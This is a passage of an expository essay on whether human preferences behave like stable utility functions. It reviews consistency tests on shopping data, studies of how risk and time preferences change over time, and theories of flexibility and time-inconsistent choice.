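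The last row of the table partly explains this. Chen and colleagues kept each month's prices and budget but shuffled the customer's spending shares among the months, up to 10,000 times. They counted a customer as an approximate utility maximizer if fewer than 5 per cent of the shuffled records scored higher than the real one. In the supermarket, more than three quarters of customers failed this test despite their high scores. These customers may still have utility functions. Someone who always spends 60 per cent of their budget on meat fits a utility function perfectly, but so does every shuffled version of their record. Their high score is therefore not evidence that they weighed meat against vegetables as prices changed.

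The supermarket index is also an unreliable measure of a person. For 938 customers with four years of records, scores from two of the years had a correlation of only 0.11 to 0.19 with scores from the other two, so the index is unlikely to correlate strongly with any other measure. In a second experiment, 302 customers divided money between two accounts, between themselves and a stranger, and between ham and tomatoes. The correlations between their consistency scores on these tasks ranged from 0.25 to 0.41. People may be somewhat consistent across laboratory tasks, or they may apply the same rule of thumb whenever they see the same kind of screen.

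The supermarket prices are also open to doubt, because Chen and colleagues took each customer's price of meat to be the average shelf price per kilogram of whatever meat that customer bought. A customer who bought mostly steak one month would therefore seem to have faced higher meat prices that month. But the results changed little when the researchers used the same monthly prices for everyone.

### Why two goods cannot reveal a longer cycle

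Both studies used only two goods at a time, either two accounts or meat and vegetables. That matters for circular preferences because, with two goods, every longer cycle contains a direct contradiction between two purchases, as Rose proved in 1958. *Transitivity of preferences: When does it matter?* (Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock, 2018) explains why.

Over three weeks, each week's prices can be expressed as fractions of that week's spending, so that every basket costs 1 in its own week. With two goods, there is always one week whose prices are both no higher, or both no lower, than some weighted average of the other two weeks' prices. Suppose week 1's prices are no higher than such an average, and that the shopper chose basket 1 over basket 2, 2 over 3, and 3 over 1. She could afford basket 3 in week 2, when she passed it over, and in week 3, when she bought it. She could therefore afford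 it at any weighted average of those weeks' prices, and so also in week 1. This means she chose basket 1 over basket 3 in week 1 and basket 3 over basket 1 in week 3, so these two choices directly contradict each other. Similar reasoning covers the other cases.

A third good removes this restriction. In the following record, someone with about $10 a week buys one box of fruit each time:

| Week | Apples | Pears | Plums | Buys |
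|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | $9 | $12 | apples |
| 2 | $12 | $10 | $9 | pears |
| 3 | $9 | $12 | $10 | plums |

The shopper chose apples over pears one week, pears over plums in another, and plums over apples in a third. No two of these choices contradict each other, because the remaining fruit was too expensive each time. The three choices are inconsistent only if preferences must be transitive, and the index is 0.90.

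A two-good experiment therefore cannot detect someone like the student whose choices among Tversky's gambles formed a circle but who rarely reversed any single choice. It instead detects people who chose A over B on one occasion and B over A on another. That pattern suggests slips or changes of mind at least as much as circular preferences.

Dembo and colleagues analysed an experiment with three assets, each paying out in a different event, which made longer cycles possible. Only 20 of 154 people were perfectly consistent, but at least 68 per cent scored above 0.9 on a stricter index that also penalises ignoring the known odds. When the researchers also required choices to fit expected utility, with all three events equally likely, the share above 0.9 fell to 29 per cent. Most of these people's choices fitted some utility function much more closely than they fitted the kind economists usually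 assume.

### A year of Danish barcodes

Crawford and Pless (2026), in *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?*, used far more detailed records. They had the daily purchases of 1,664 Danish households in 2015, identified by barcode. An average household shopped on 129 days and bought about 490 different products. The average index was only 0.51, whereas two earlier studies of grocery records had found averages of 0.97 and 0.99. (Households that reported more stress or more worry about money scored slightly higher, hence the title.)

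Crawford and Pless conclude that the households wasted almost half of their day-to-day budgets. They attribute the difference from earlier studies mainly to having more observations, since those studies had combined purchases into 24 or 26 monthly totals. But 129 shopping days make more than 8,000 pairs, and the worst contradiction among them determines the index. An index of 0.51 therefore doesn't measure how much a household wasted in a typical week.

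Missing prices make extreme cases more likely. A household bought about eight products per trip, so the records lacked about 98 per cent of the prices needed to work out what one day's basket would have cost on another day. Crawford and Pless filled each gap with a price drawn at random from those observed for the same product, repeated this 1,000 times, and averaged the results. An unlucky draw can make a household's choices on two ordinary shopping days appear to contradict each other.

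They also used the draws to test how much transitivity matters. For each draw, they calculated the index once from direct contradictions alone and once from cycles of any length. The two scores differed in 7.7 per cent of the average household's draws. They differ only when the worst contradiction is a longer cycle, so a household could have many milder cycles that never affect the figure. Direct contradictions therefore account for nearly all of the measured inefficiency. Crawford and Pless cite a lower figure, 2.39 per cent of cases, from Cherchye and his co-authors.

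A direct contradiction between two purchases has two possible explanations, and Crawford and Pless illustrate both with the same pair of purchases. The shopper may have had fixed tastes and spent more than necessary to satisfy them, or may have chosen perfectly both times while their tastes changed in between. No one can tell which happened from prices and quantities alone. Crawford and Pless prefer the first explanation because wasted money can be calculated and tastes can't be observed, but this convenience doesn't make it more likely.

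Sometimes neither explanation is right. Crawford and Pless argue that their model allows for someone who buys soap one day and paper towels another, which is true if prices stay the same. But suppose soap costs $10 and towels $8 on the day the soap runs out, and the prices are reversed on the day the towels run out. The shopper buys the more expensive item both times, so the index is 0.80. The shopper's situation has changed but their preferences haven't, as with the man at the buffet who moves on from steak to salad.

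### Records that almost anyone would pass

Adding goods makes longer cycles possible, but it also makes the test easier to pass. Crawford and Tian measure this by the share of all possible purchases that satisfy the axiom, or the chance that a shopper who divided money at random would pass. In their illustration with two budgets, the share is about 82 per cent for two goods and 95 per cent for three. With ten purchases and price differences like those in American grocery records, it exceeds 90 per cent once there are nine goods and is 99.96 per cent with 24.

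A contradiction requires a shopper to spend heavily on whatever is relatively expensive that week. When random spending is spread over many goods, the expensive and cheap ones tend to balance out, so each basket costs about what average prices would suggest. Crawford and Tian prove that, for a fixed number of purchases and under mild conditions on prices, the chance of a contradiction shrinks exponentially as goods are added. More purchases raise it only slightly: with 50 purchases and 20 goods, random spending still passes 95 per cent of the time.

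The low Danish scores are consistent with this result because the theorem applies to money spread at random over all the goods, while real households buy a handful of products each day and none of the others. For the same reason, the theorem can't be used to work out the chance that a Danish household would have passed by luck.

Researchers can make the test harder to pass by assuming that people decide about each group of goods separately. If 24 goods are split into six groups of four, only about 7 per cent of random records pass. But a shopper may fail only because they do not group goods that way.

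Rising spending can also hide a change in tastes. If someone can afford more of everything each year and spends their whole budget, they could not have afforded any new basket in an earlier year. The record then contains no contradictions, even if the person has gone from loving meat to avoiding it. Passing the consistency test shows only that one fixed utility function could have produced the purchases.

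### Dividing a public budget

*How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (Amster, Akirav and colleagues, 2025) avoided the problem of prices by asking people to compare budgets directly. Participants in Israel, recruited through an internet panel, said how they would ideally divide a public budget, for example among three ministries. They then saw pairs of budgets that differed from their ideal and chose one from each pair.

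In one poll, the first three budgets each gave 80 per cent to one purpose and 10 per cent to each of the other two. The researchers made three milder versions of this group by moving its budgets a quarter, half or three quarters of the way towards the participant's own ideal. This gave four groups of three budgets and 12 pairwise questions. Of the 76 people who passed the attention checks, 69 gave transitive answers in every group. If all 76 had answered at random, about 24 would have done so. In one of the rare cycles, a participant chose 25/50/25 over 42/32/26, 42/32/26 over 25/32/43, and 25/32/43 over 25/50/25.

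Only 26 people ranked the three budgets in the same order in all four groups. Mistakes alone could explain this if people made them on about 9 per cent of questions, but if that rate applied equally to every question, only about 55 people would have been transitive throughout, and 69 were. Mistakes between budgets of similar value fit the results better, because swapping two neighbours in a ranking changes the order without creating a cycle. Some people's preferences may also have been different for the milder budgets.

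These figures describe attentive people who had to state a preference. Amster and colleagues did not let respondents express indifference, and across all their polls they discarded more than a third of the responses for failing attention checks.

The 43 people whose rankings were always transitive but changed from one group to another may still have utility functions, because the budgets in the four groups are different options. Someone with a utility function can rank defence above education at 80 per cent of the budget but not at 50 per cent. However, a government that knew only how these people ranked the extreme budgets could not safely infer how they would rank the moderate ones it was considering.

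## How much people's preferences change over time

When a shopper's purchases contradict each other, the records rarely show whether the shopper made a mistake or now wants something else. Researchers can learn more by asking the same people the same question again weeks or years later. They have done this mostly for willingness to take risks and willingness to wait for money. Many people answer differently the second time, but that doesn't necessarily mean that what they want has changed.

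### Four kinds of change

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal each rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, and do so again a year later. The last two columns show two possible sets of second-year ratings.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 if everyone grows more cautious | Year 2 if two people trade places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Ben | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Cal | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Average | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Correlation with year 1 | | 1 | 0.5 |

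The correlation between people's scores at two times measures how well they keep their relative positions. It is 1 if they keep them exactly and about 0 if the first score doesn't help predict the second. If everyone grows more cautious by the same amount, the correlation stays at 1 even though the average willingness to take risks falls. It drops if two people swap scores, which leaves the average unchanged.

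Ann's score can also change for two other reasons. Her willingness to take risks may vary from day to day around a steady level, and so differ between the two interviews. Or her preferences may not have changed, but she misread the question, which is measurement error.

Psychologists usually call a trait stable if people keep their ranking relative to one another, whereas standard economic theory assumes that each person's preferences stay fixed. If everyone grows more cautious but the ranking stays the same, risk preferences are stable only in the first sense, and a utility function estimated earlier would predict bolder choices than people now make. Schildberg-Hörisch (2018), in *Are Risk Preferences Stable?*, concludes that people's risk preferences are moderately stable, but not stable enough to meet the economists' assumption. She suggests treating a person's risk preference as a distribution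 whose mean shifts slowly over the years, with emotions, stress and tiredness moving the person above or below that mean.

### Correcting for unreliable measurement

Errors of measurement lower the correlation between two dates even if nobody has changed. Suppose each score is the person's true level plus a random error, and differences in true levels account for 60 per cent of the variance in scores. The reliability of the measure is then 0.6. Errors made on one date are unrelated to errors made on the other, so only the true levels can produce a correlation:

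observed correlation = reliability × correlation between true levels.

If nobody's true level had changed, the observed correlation would have been 0.6, not 1. So if the observed correlation is 0.4, the correlation between true levels is 0.4 / 0.6, or about 0.67.

Estimates of how much preferences change depend heavily on the reliability of the measure. If reliability were 0.4 instead of 0.6, an observed correlation of 0.4 would mean that everyone had kept the same rank relative to other people. If it were 0.8, the true correlation would be only 0.5. Researchers often have to estimate reliability from repeated answers too, so a mood that fades before the next interview counts as error, even if the person really did want something different that day.

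### Willingness to take risks

Chuang and Schechter (2015), in *Stability of Experimental and Survey Measures of Risk, Time, and Social Preferences*, collected 18 studies that had measured the same people's attitude to risk at least twice. The correlations ranged from −0.38, among 23 American farmers, to 0.68, among 53 Dutch students. The seven studies that reported a correlation for more than 100 people gave a narrower range:

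| People | Time between measurements | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 109 American business students | 3 weeks | 0.55 |
| 489 Swedish twins | 1 year | 0.48 |
| 205 Dutch farmers | 1 year | 0.44 |
| 700 older Americans | 2 years | 0.27 |
| 666 Italian investors | 2 years | 0.13 |
| 124 American children and parents | 3 years | 0.20 to 0.38 |
| 12,000 older Americans | several years | 0.18 |

Chuang and Schechter saw no clear difference between short and long intervals across all the studies. In these seven, however, every correlation over a year or less is higher than every correlation over a longer period. Random error alone would lower the correlation by the same amount however long the gap, so a continuing fall suggests that people's preferences themselves change. The evidence is weak because the studies used different people and different questions. The true correlations may also be lower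 than the published ones, since researchers who find no correlation are less likely to write up their results.

People's ratings of their own willingness to take risks are more stable over time than their choices between lotteries. Mata, Frey and colleagues (2018), in *Risk Preference*, combined earlier results and found that measurements taken five years apart had a correlation of about 0.5 for self-ratings and about 0.2 for lottery choices. For comparison, the correlation for major personality traits is about 0.6 after ten years.

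Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, had far more data, with 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 people in 33 long-running surveys. They fitted a curve to the correlations at different intervals, which let them separate random error from lasting change. Random error lowers the whole curve, while lasting change makes it slope downwards. They estimated these reliabilities:

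| Kind of measure | Example | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rating | "Are you generally willing to take risks?" | 0.61 |
| Reported behaviour | number of alcoholic drinks in the past week | 0.60 |
| Choices in a task | share of risky gambles chosen | 0.25 |

Dividing the five-year correlations by these reliability estimates corrects them for measurement noise. The correlation rises from 0.5 to 0.82 for self-ratings (0.5/0.61) and from 0.2 to 0.80 for lottery choices (0.2/0.25). On this rough calculation, people's true levels are about equally stable on both measures, and the choices look less stable only because they contain more noise. Bagaïni and colleagues likewise found similar patterns of lasting change for all three kinds of measure. But the reliability of choices could plausibly be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.34, so the corrected correlation for lotteries could be as low as 0.6 or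 as high as 1.

The reliability of reported behaviour also varied widely between activities. It was 0.91 for smoking but only 0.18 for ethical matters. Smoking may not reflect people's preferences, though, because addiction can keep them smoking when they want to stop. Self-ratings were more stable in middle age than among the young or the old, but the stability of choices in tasks showed no clear pattern with age.

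### Stable answers about oneself, unstable choices

Self-ratings are more reliable than choices between gambles, but the two are only weakly correlated. Bagaïni and colleagues found correlations of about 0.1 or lower between measures of different kinds. Correcting a correlation of 0.1 for the reliabilities of self-ratings and choices raises it only to about 0.26. So the fact that a person consistently describes herself as cautious is poor evidence that a utility function fitted to her choices between gambles will still fit in five years.

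In Chuang and Schechter's review, choices for real money were about as stable as hypothetical ones, so payment does not seem to explain differences in stability. The difficulty of the questions may matter more. Chuang and Schechter also followed households in rural Paraguay, where the median adult in their sample had five years of schooling. One question offered a choice between 50,000 guaraníes for certain and a gamble with equal chances of paying 50,000 or 100,000. The gamble could not pay less than the sure sum, yet 19 per cent of people chose the sure sum in 2007 and 27 per cent in 2009, even after a second explanation. If as many others picked the gamble without understanding it, between 38 and 54 per cent of people did not understand the question.

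The correlation between these risk choices in 2007 and 2009 was −0.06, based on 49 people. Excluding those who had turned down the obviously better gamble did not raise it. By contrast, the same villagers' answers about how many people in the village they trusted had a correlation of 0.53 between the two years. The villagers also played the same games of dividing money with other villagers in both years, and the correlations between their choices ranged from −0.12 to 0.14.

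Choice tasks can give more consistent results with different participants and shorter gaps between sessions. Wölbert and Riedl (2013), in *Measuring Time and Risk Preferences*, found high reliability and called individual characteristics "remarkably stable". Dutch students repeated the tasks after five to ten weeks, and the correlations between their two sets of results were 0.36 to 0.68 for risk and 0.61 to 0.68 for patience.

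People can also change their choices without changing their utility functions. Suppose a woman's utility is the logarithm of all the money she has that month, and she can take 50,000 guaraníes or an equal chance of 20,000 and 100,000. If she has no other money, she values the gamble the same as a guaranteed 44,700 or so, and she takes the 50,000. If she has another 100,000 from selling a pig, the gamble leaves her with 120,000 or 200,000, which she values the same as a guaranteed 154,900 or so. Taking the 50,000 would leave her with only 150,000, so she now gambles, even though her utility function is the same. Chuang and Schechter allowed for income in their analysis, and the risk choices still showed no stability.

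### Patience from one year to the next

In *Temporal Stability of Time Preferences*, Meier and Sprenger measured patience at a Boston centre that gave low-income people free help with their tax returns. In 2007 and again in 2008, visitors made 22 choices between $50 and a smaller sum that would arrive one or six months sooner. One person in ten received the sum they had chosen in one of the questions.

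The group as a whole hardly changed. In both years, about 55 per cent of people preferred $35 straight away to $50 in a month, but only about 40 per cent preferred $35 in six months to $50 in seven. Judged only by these averages, patience looks almost perfectly stable.

Choices were less stable among the 203 people who took part in both years and answered each list consistently. They made the same choice 73 per cent of the time, whereas two unrelated sets of answers would have agreed about half the time. The correlation between their choices in the two years was 0.46. It was lower for the two numbers that economists calculate from such choices, at 0.36 for the extra weight a person gives to immediate money and 0.25 for the monthly discount rate. The 73 per cent figure may overstate how stable their patience was. Many visitors always took the earlier payment or always took the later one, so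 a moderate change in patience would not have shown up in their answers.

Independent mistakes on each question cannot explain the differences between years. Meier and Sprenger simulated people with fixed preferences who sometimes chose by mistake. With about as much random error as earlier studies had found, the simulation almost exactly reproduced the real correlation between years (0.45). But more than 99 per cent of the simulated people also contradicted themselves within a single list, for example by refusing $47 now in favour of $50 later and then accepting $44 now. Only 14 per cent of the real participants did so. People chose consistently on the day but differently a year later, either because they wanted something different or because they had settled on a rough cut-off each time without much thought.

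### Does the delay matter, or the date?

The visitors in Boston were less patient about money they could have immediately than about money in six months. Someone like this may plan to wait for a larger sum but take a smaller one when the day comes. They can do this while following the same rule every day, even though it can look like a change in preferences. In *Time Consistency*, Halevy (2015) designed an experiment to distinguish these people from those whose preferences do change with the date.

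He had students at the University of British Columbia say how much they would need in order to wait a week for $100. They answered once about the present and once about a date four weeks ahead, and when that date arrived they answered again. The amounts below, for two imaginary students, show why he needed all three questions:

| Asked in | $100 when? | Dan needs, to wait one more week | Eva needs, to wait one more week |
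|---|---|---|---|
| Week 0 | week 0 | $105 | $102 |
| Week 0 | week 4 | $102 | $102 |
| Week 4 | week 4 | $105 | $105 |

Suppose the university offers each of them $103 in week 5 instead of $100 in week 4. In week 0 both plan to wait for the $103, but in week 4 both take the $100. Dan's preferences haven't changed. On any date, he wants $5 extra to wait a week for money he could have at once, and $2 extra to add a week to a wait that is already long. In week 0 Eva wanted the same amount extra in either case, but by week 4 she had become less patient. The same function of amount and delay describes Dan's preferences on both dates, while Eva's require a new function in week 4.

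Halevy calls preferences stationary if the first two answers agree, time invariant if the first and third agree, and time consistent if the second and third agree. If any two of these properties hold, so does the third. Many economists had measured only the first two answers and assumed time invariance, so they would have concluded that Eva keeps to her plans.

Halevy ran the main experiment with 117 students. In a second version, 59 students chose again after five weeks instead of four, without knowing in advance that they would.

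| Pattern of answers | Main experiment | Main experiment, ignoring differences of $1 | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three the same | 35% | 48% | 37% |
| Only first and third the same (like Dan) | 10% | 9% | 10% |
| Only first and second the same (like Eva) | 21% | 21% | 20% |
| Only second and third the same | 13% | 12% | 5% |
| All three different | 21% | 10% | 27% |

Dan's pattern was rarer than Eva's, though it gets most of the attention in the literature on impatience. Only 3 of the 12 students in his row of the main experiment needed more to give up immediate money, as he does, and the other nine needed less. In all, 55 per cent of the students gave different answers about an immediate $100 in week 0 and week 4, or 43 per cent if differences of $1 don't count.

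Some of these students may have answered differently because they were short of cash rather than because their attitude to waiting had changed. Twenty-five students took the immediate $100 every time in at least one of the two weeks, and 21 of them answered differently in the other week. Others may have answered imprecisely. Halevy did not repeat any question on the same day, so an answer that varied by a dollar or two would count as a change over time. Ignoring differences of $1 halves the share of students with three different answers but leaves the share who answered like Eva unchanged.

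### Hunger

Some changes in preference have an obvious cause, such as hunger. In an experiment from Read and van Leeuwen's *Predicting Hunger*, people chose whether to receive fruit or junk food a week later. Some would get the snack late in the afternoon, when they were likely to be hungry, and others just after lunch. The researchers also varied whether people were hungry when they chose.

Among people choosing a snack for the late afternoon, 78 per cent of those who were already hungry picked junk food, compared with 56 per cent of those who had just eaten. For a snack after lunch, the figures were 42 and 26 per cent. People evidently took their future hunger into account, since they picked junk food more often for the late afternoon. A utility function can allow for this, as it can for the man at the buffet.

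The effect of present hunger is harder to reconcile with a stable utility function. How hungry someone is on Tuesday doesn't affect what they will enjoy the following Tuesday, yet it shifted their choices by 16 to 22 percentage points. People seem to have treated a passing state as if it would last. An adviser who asked them about next week's snack would get a different answer before lunch than after it.

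### Crises and disasters

Hunger can change a person's preferences for a few hours, while a financial crisis might change them for years. The economists Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel reported in 2011 that people who have lived through economic shocks are less willing to take risks. Their surveys compared people with different histories and did not follow any one person through a change.

Luigi Guiso and his colleagues followed the same people, the 666 Italian investors in the earlier table, from before the financial crisis to after it. As a group, the investors became more averse to risk. Their ranking from least to most risk-averse also changed greatly, as the correlation of 0.13 between the two measurements shows. According to Chuang and Schechter, none of the changes in the investors' own circumstances explained their aversion to risk.

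It is unclear whether a crisis changes people's preferences or their expectations. An investor who expects shares to fall will hold fewer of them even if she dislikes risk no more than before. In *Risk preferences and economic shocks*, Dorlöchter and Amann held expectations fixed in a laboratory and imposed only a loss of wealth. The loss had no significant effect on participants' risk preferences. A laboratory loss is mild compared with losing one's savings, but the result fits the view that crises change behavior partly by changing expectations. Measures of patience have the same problem. In American surveys from the 1970s, people demanded more interest for waiting as inflation rose, which makes sense if they expected money to buy less the next year.

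Studies disagree about how natural disasters affect people's willingness to take risks. Of the studies that Chuang and Schechter list, five found that earthquakes, floods and similar events made people more averse to risk, six found that they made people less averse, and two found no consistent effect. Most researchers in this field had no measurements from before the disaster, so they could not rule out that the people it hit already differed from their neighbours. The effects might also depend on the kind of disaster, or the measures may be too noisy to reveal them.

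Taking part in an experiment may change later answers. In 2002, villagers in Paraguay bet on the roll of a die. Five years later, they made about 0.2 more risky choices out of five for each extra point they had rolled. Chuang and Schechter found no sign that the lucky villagers took more risks in their farming, so the villagers had probably learned something about the researchers' games rather than become more willing to take risks.

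### Do people see change coming?

In 2013 the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson argued that people of all ages underestimate how much they will change. They asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 either how much they had changed over the past ten years or how much they expected to change over the next ten. People of a given age reported more change over the past decade than people ten years younger predicted for the next. In one study, people said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, while others said they would pay only $80 to see a concert today by the band that had been their favourite ten years before.

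People could predict little change in themselves without being under any illusion. Suppose a woman rates herself 5 out of 10 for adventurousness and thinks she is equally likely to be at 3 or 7 in ten years. Her best single guess is 5, so she predicts no change. In ten years she will report a change of two points in either case. If researchers compared the average size of predicted and remembered changes, she would seem not to have expected to change, even though she fully expected to.

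Another weakness is the reliance on memory, because people may exaggerate how different they used to be. Quoidbach and his colleagues compared the remembered changes in personality with an American survey that had measured the same people about ten years apart, and found changes of similar size. But measurement error makes a person's two scores differ even if their personality has stayed the same, so the survey also overstates real change.

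The band prices avoid some of these problems, since a favourite has little room to rise and a lot of room to fall, but inflation accounts for part of the gap. If prices rise by 2.5 per cent a year, a ticket worth $80 today will cost about $102 in ten years. That leaves $27 of the $49 difference unexplained, and some of that may reflect the fading appeal of ageing bands. The snack experiment is clearer evidence of poor foresight, because present hunger should not have affected choices for the following week.

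### How much of the change is predictable?

Mata and colleagues report that people followed over many years tend to rate themselves as less willing to take risks as they get older. Age therefore predicts some of the change in a group's average willingness to take risks, but individuals also become more or less willing relative to others their age.

Changes in people's circumstances have done little to predict these individual changes. Meier and Sprenger had unusually good data on circumstances because they could see participants' tax returns. Of the 203 participants who returned, 27 per cent saw their income rise by at least 30 per cent between the two years, 17 per cent saw it fall by at least 30 per cent, and 13 per cent moved into or out of unemployment. Yet income, age, family size, unemployment and changes in them explained only 3 to 8 per cent of the variation in how people's choices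 changed. The fullest analysis used 17 background variables, and with 203 people, 17 irrelevant variables would be expected to explain about 8 per cent by chance.

In Paraguay, illness, theft and changes in income did not consistently affect people's choices about risk or patience. But in Mali, people interviewed every week became more patient after gains in income or savings and less patient after setbacks. Low-income Americans are more eager for immediate money just before payday, but not for other immediate rewards, which suggests that they want the money sooner because they are short of cash.

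Part of the unexplained remainder is measurement error. In the earlier example, the observed correlation is 0.4 and the reliability is 0.6. If the scores have a variance of 1 on each date, the changes in score have a variance of 2 × (1 − 0.4) = 1.2. Measurement error contributes 0.4 on each date, or 0.8 in total. Two thirds of the variation in people's apparent changes would therefore be error, which no fact about their lives could predict. The other third would be real change, and the correlation between people's true levels on the two dates would be 0.67. Researchers can't yet predict the direction of that change for most people in these studies.

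## Whether a utility function stays useful when preferences drift

A utility function starts to go out of date as soon as someone has estimated it. In the discussion under *Humans don't generally have utility functions*, the commenter who suggested that people have quickly changing utility functions admitted that this is hardly different from having none. Suppose Nora's preference between tea and coffee changes with the weather, the nearest cup or the last song she heard. She has a utility function at every instant, because she always prefers one of the two. But applying decision theory to a single instant gives her little advice beyond taking the drink she already prefers. People use preferences from one time to predict, plan or advise for a later time, and by then Nora's utility function may have changed.

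The objection is right if nothing carries over from one utility function to the next. Usually something does, and the more that carries over, the more useful the original function remains.

### How much an old ranking is worth

An invented illustration shows how usefulness declines. Let D be the difference in utility between options A and B for Nora today, and D′ the difference when she lives with the result. Suppose that D and D′ follow a joint normal distribution, each with mean zero and the same spread, and that the correlation between them is ρ. If she chooses by today's ranking, the chance that her later ranking agrees is

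1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

The last column of the table compares Nora, who follows today's ranking, with someone who knows the later ranking in advance. It gives Nora's average advantage over a coin toss as a share of that person's.

| Correlation ρ | Later ranking agrees | Share of the attainable gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 86% | 90% |
| 0.7 | 75% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 56% | 20% |
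| 0 | 50% | 0% |

Both results follow from splitting the later difference into two parts. If we measure utility so that the spread is 1, then

D′ = ρD + √(1 − ρ²) × Z,

where Z is a normal variable with spread 1 that has nothing to do with D. The Z part helps Nora as often as it hurts her, so on average she keeps only the fraction ρ of today's advantage. For the chance of agreement, plot D along one axis and Z along the other. Every direction from the centre is equally likely. The line that separates positive from negative D′ is tilted from the corresponding line for D by an angle of arccos(ρ). The two rankings disagree in the two wedges between these lines, which together cover arccos(ρ)/π of the circle.

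At a correlation of 0.5, Nora's later ranking disagrees with her earlier one in a third of cases, yet she still gets half the attainable gain. Most reversals happen when the options are close in value, so she loses little from them. The illustration also assumes that neither option is better on average, which leaves out easy choices. For example, Nora may waver between tea and coffee but never prefer salt water to either.

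An old ranking is useless only when ρ is zero. When ρ is negative, following the ranking is worse than tossing a coin, but anyone who knows that ρ is negative can choose the lower-ranked option instead.

The time between estimating a utility function and using it matters as much as how fast preferences change. If the correlation between estimated and current preferences is multiplied by 0.9 each week, it falls to 0.66 after four weeks, 0.35 after ten and 0.06 after 26. The same function could then be a good guide to this month's shopping but almost useless for choosing a two-year lease.

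Rapid changes can do less harm than slow ones if they cancel out. Suppose half the variation in Nora's utility differences is a steady component and half is a mood that is new each day. Her utilities on any two days have a correlation of only 0.5. But an adviser who averages her answers over many days can isolate the steady component, which has a correlation of 0.71 with her utilities on any later day.

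Averaging can also remove the information needed to predict choices. The professor who always picks the meeting place nearest her classroom gave the nearest place a utility of 2, the middle one 1 and the farthest 0. Over her three teaching days, each place averages 1, so her average utility function can't predict where she will choose to meet, even though anyone with her timetable could predict it every time.

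The correlations from studies of risk and patience don't belong in the table because they compare different people, while ρ concerns the differences in utility between one person's options.

### Paying to keep options open

Planning looks harder than prediction, because a planner has to act before she knows what she will want. Suppose Nora is choosing between a walking holiday, A, and a week in a city, B. By the time she leaves, she will be in one of two moods, with equal chances. In one mood A is worth 10 to her and B is worth 2, and in the other the values are reversed. Booking either holiday now gives her an average of

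0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6.

If she can wait and choose on the day, she gets 10 units of utility in either mood, so she should give up as many as 4 units for a booking she can change.

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied choices of this kind as choices among menus, which are sets of options from which the person will later pick one. Nora values the menus {A} and {B} at 6 each and the menu {A, B} at 10. Someone with fixed and known tastes would value {A, B} at no more than 6, so the extra value suggests that Nora expects her tastes to vary. Kreps proved that if a person never considers a menu worse for having more options, and meets a further consistency condition, her choices among menus look like those of someone uncertain about her future tastes.

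Nora's ranking of the holidays changes with her mood, but her ranking of the menus stays the same, so she has a stable utility function over menus. Her future mood enters the calculation as the weather would. The causes of her mood can be trivial, as long as she knows the odds of each mood and can choose a holiday after it arrives.

The more stable her tastes, the less flexibility is worth. If A is her favourite today and stays so with probability q, booking it now gives 10q + 2(1 − q), so flexibility adds 8(1 − q), which is 4 units when q is 0.5 but only 0.4 when q is 0.95. *Dynamic Preference for Flexibility* extends the idea to people who face such choices repeatedly, as when they decide each year how much to save. In one version of the model, the person expects the same spread of tastes every year, while in another, this year's taste affects the odds for next year's.

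It is harder for an observer to work out the odds that Nora has in mind. If the chance of a mood is halved and the utilities in it are doubled, its contribution to the value of every menu stays the same, since 0.5 × 10 equals 0.25 × 20. In Kreps's original theory, an observer could not even recover a unique list of moods. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini solved that problem in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (2001) by considering a richer collection of menus, whose items are lotteries. Ahn and Sarver recovered the odds too, by combining a person's choices of menu with her later choices from those menus. If Nora picks the walking holiday half the time, the chance of the mood in which she prefers it is a half.

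Their method also shows whether people predict their own tastes correctly or overlook some of them. This partly answers the complaint that changing utility functions are an empty idea. If someone pays to keep A available but never picks it, or refuses to pay and then regularly wishes for A, she contradicts the theory that she knows how her tastes vary.

### Reversals one can see coming

Nora is happy to let her later mood decide, but other people know what they will want later and would rather not get it. According to Shefrin (2025), economists who speak of changing utility functions typically mean that people appear to change their minds over time, for instance by repeatedly putting off a task. The classic analysis is Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955).

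Suppose Felix has a bottle of wine that improves with age. He counts enjoyment today at full value and any later enjoyment at half.

| When he drinks it | Enjoyment | Value seen from week 1 | Value seen from week 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 6 | 6 | |
| Week 2 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Week 3 | 16 | 8 | 8 |

In week 1, his best plan is to wait until week 3. In week 2, he would rather drink the wine at once. What happens depends on whether he foresees this and whether he can do anything about it:

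- **Naive:** Felix plans to wait until week 3, then drinks the wine in week 2. Seen from week 1, this is worth 5.
- **Precommitting:** He gives the bottle to a friend who will return it in week 3. Seen from week 1, this is worth 8.
- **Consistent planning:** He has no such friend and knows that he won't last until week 3. His real choice is between 6 now and 5 next week, so he drinks the wine now.

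Strotz calls the naive person a spendthrift and the consistent planner thrifty. These labels don't always fit. With foresight alone, Felix opens the bottle even earlier than he would without it.

The trouble comes from how Felix discounts the future. In week 1 he gives weeks 2 and 3 equal weight, but in week 2 he gives week 3 only half the weight of week 2. Strotz proved that when the weight on a future date depends only on how far away it is, a person is sure to keep to his plans only if he discounts at a constant rate, so that enjoyment t weeks away has weight kᵗ for some fixed k. With weights of 1, ½ and ¼, for example, Felix would give week 3 half the weight of week 2 in both week 1 and week 2, so the passing of a week would give him no reason to change his mind.

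A forecaster can easily predict what Felix will do, because the same rule describes him every week, as it did Dan in the study of patience. It is harder to work out what would be best for him, because the rule gives one answer in week 1 and another in week 2.

Strotz thought that people often pay to bind themselves. They join savings clubs that pay poor interest, and Strotz himself took his nine-month salary in twelve instalments, although he could have used the interest. He thought people don't do this more often because they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities, which also makes them pay for flexibility.

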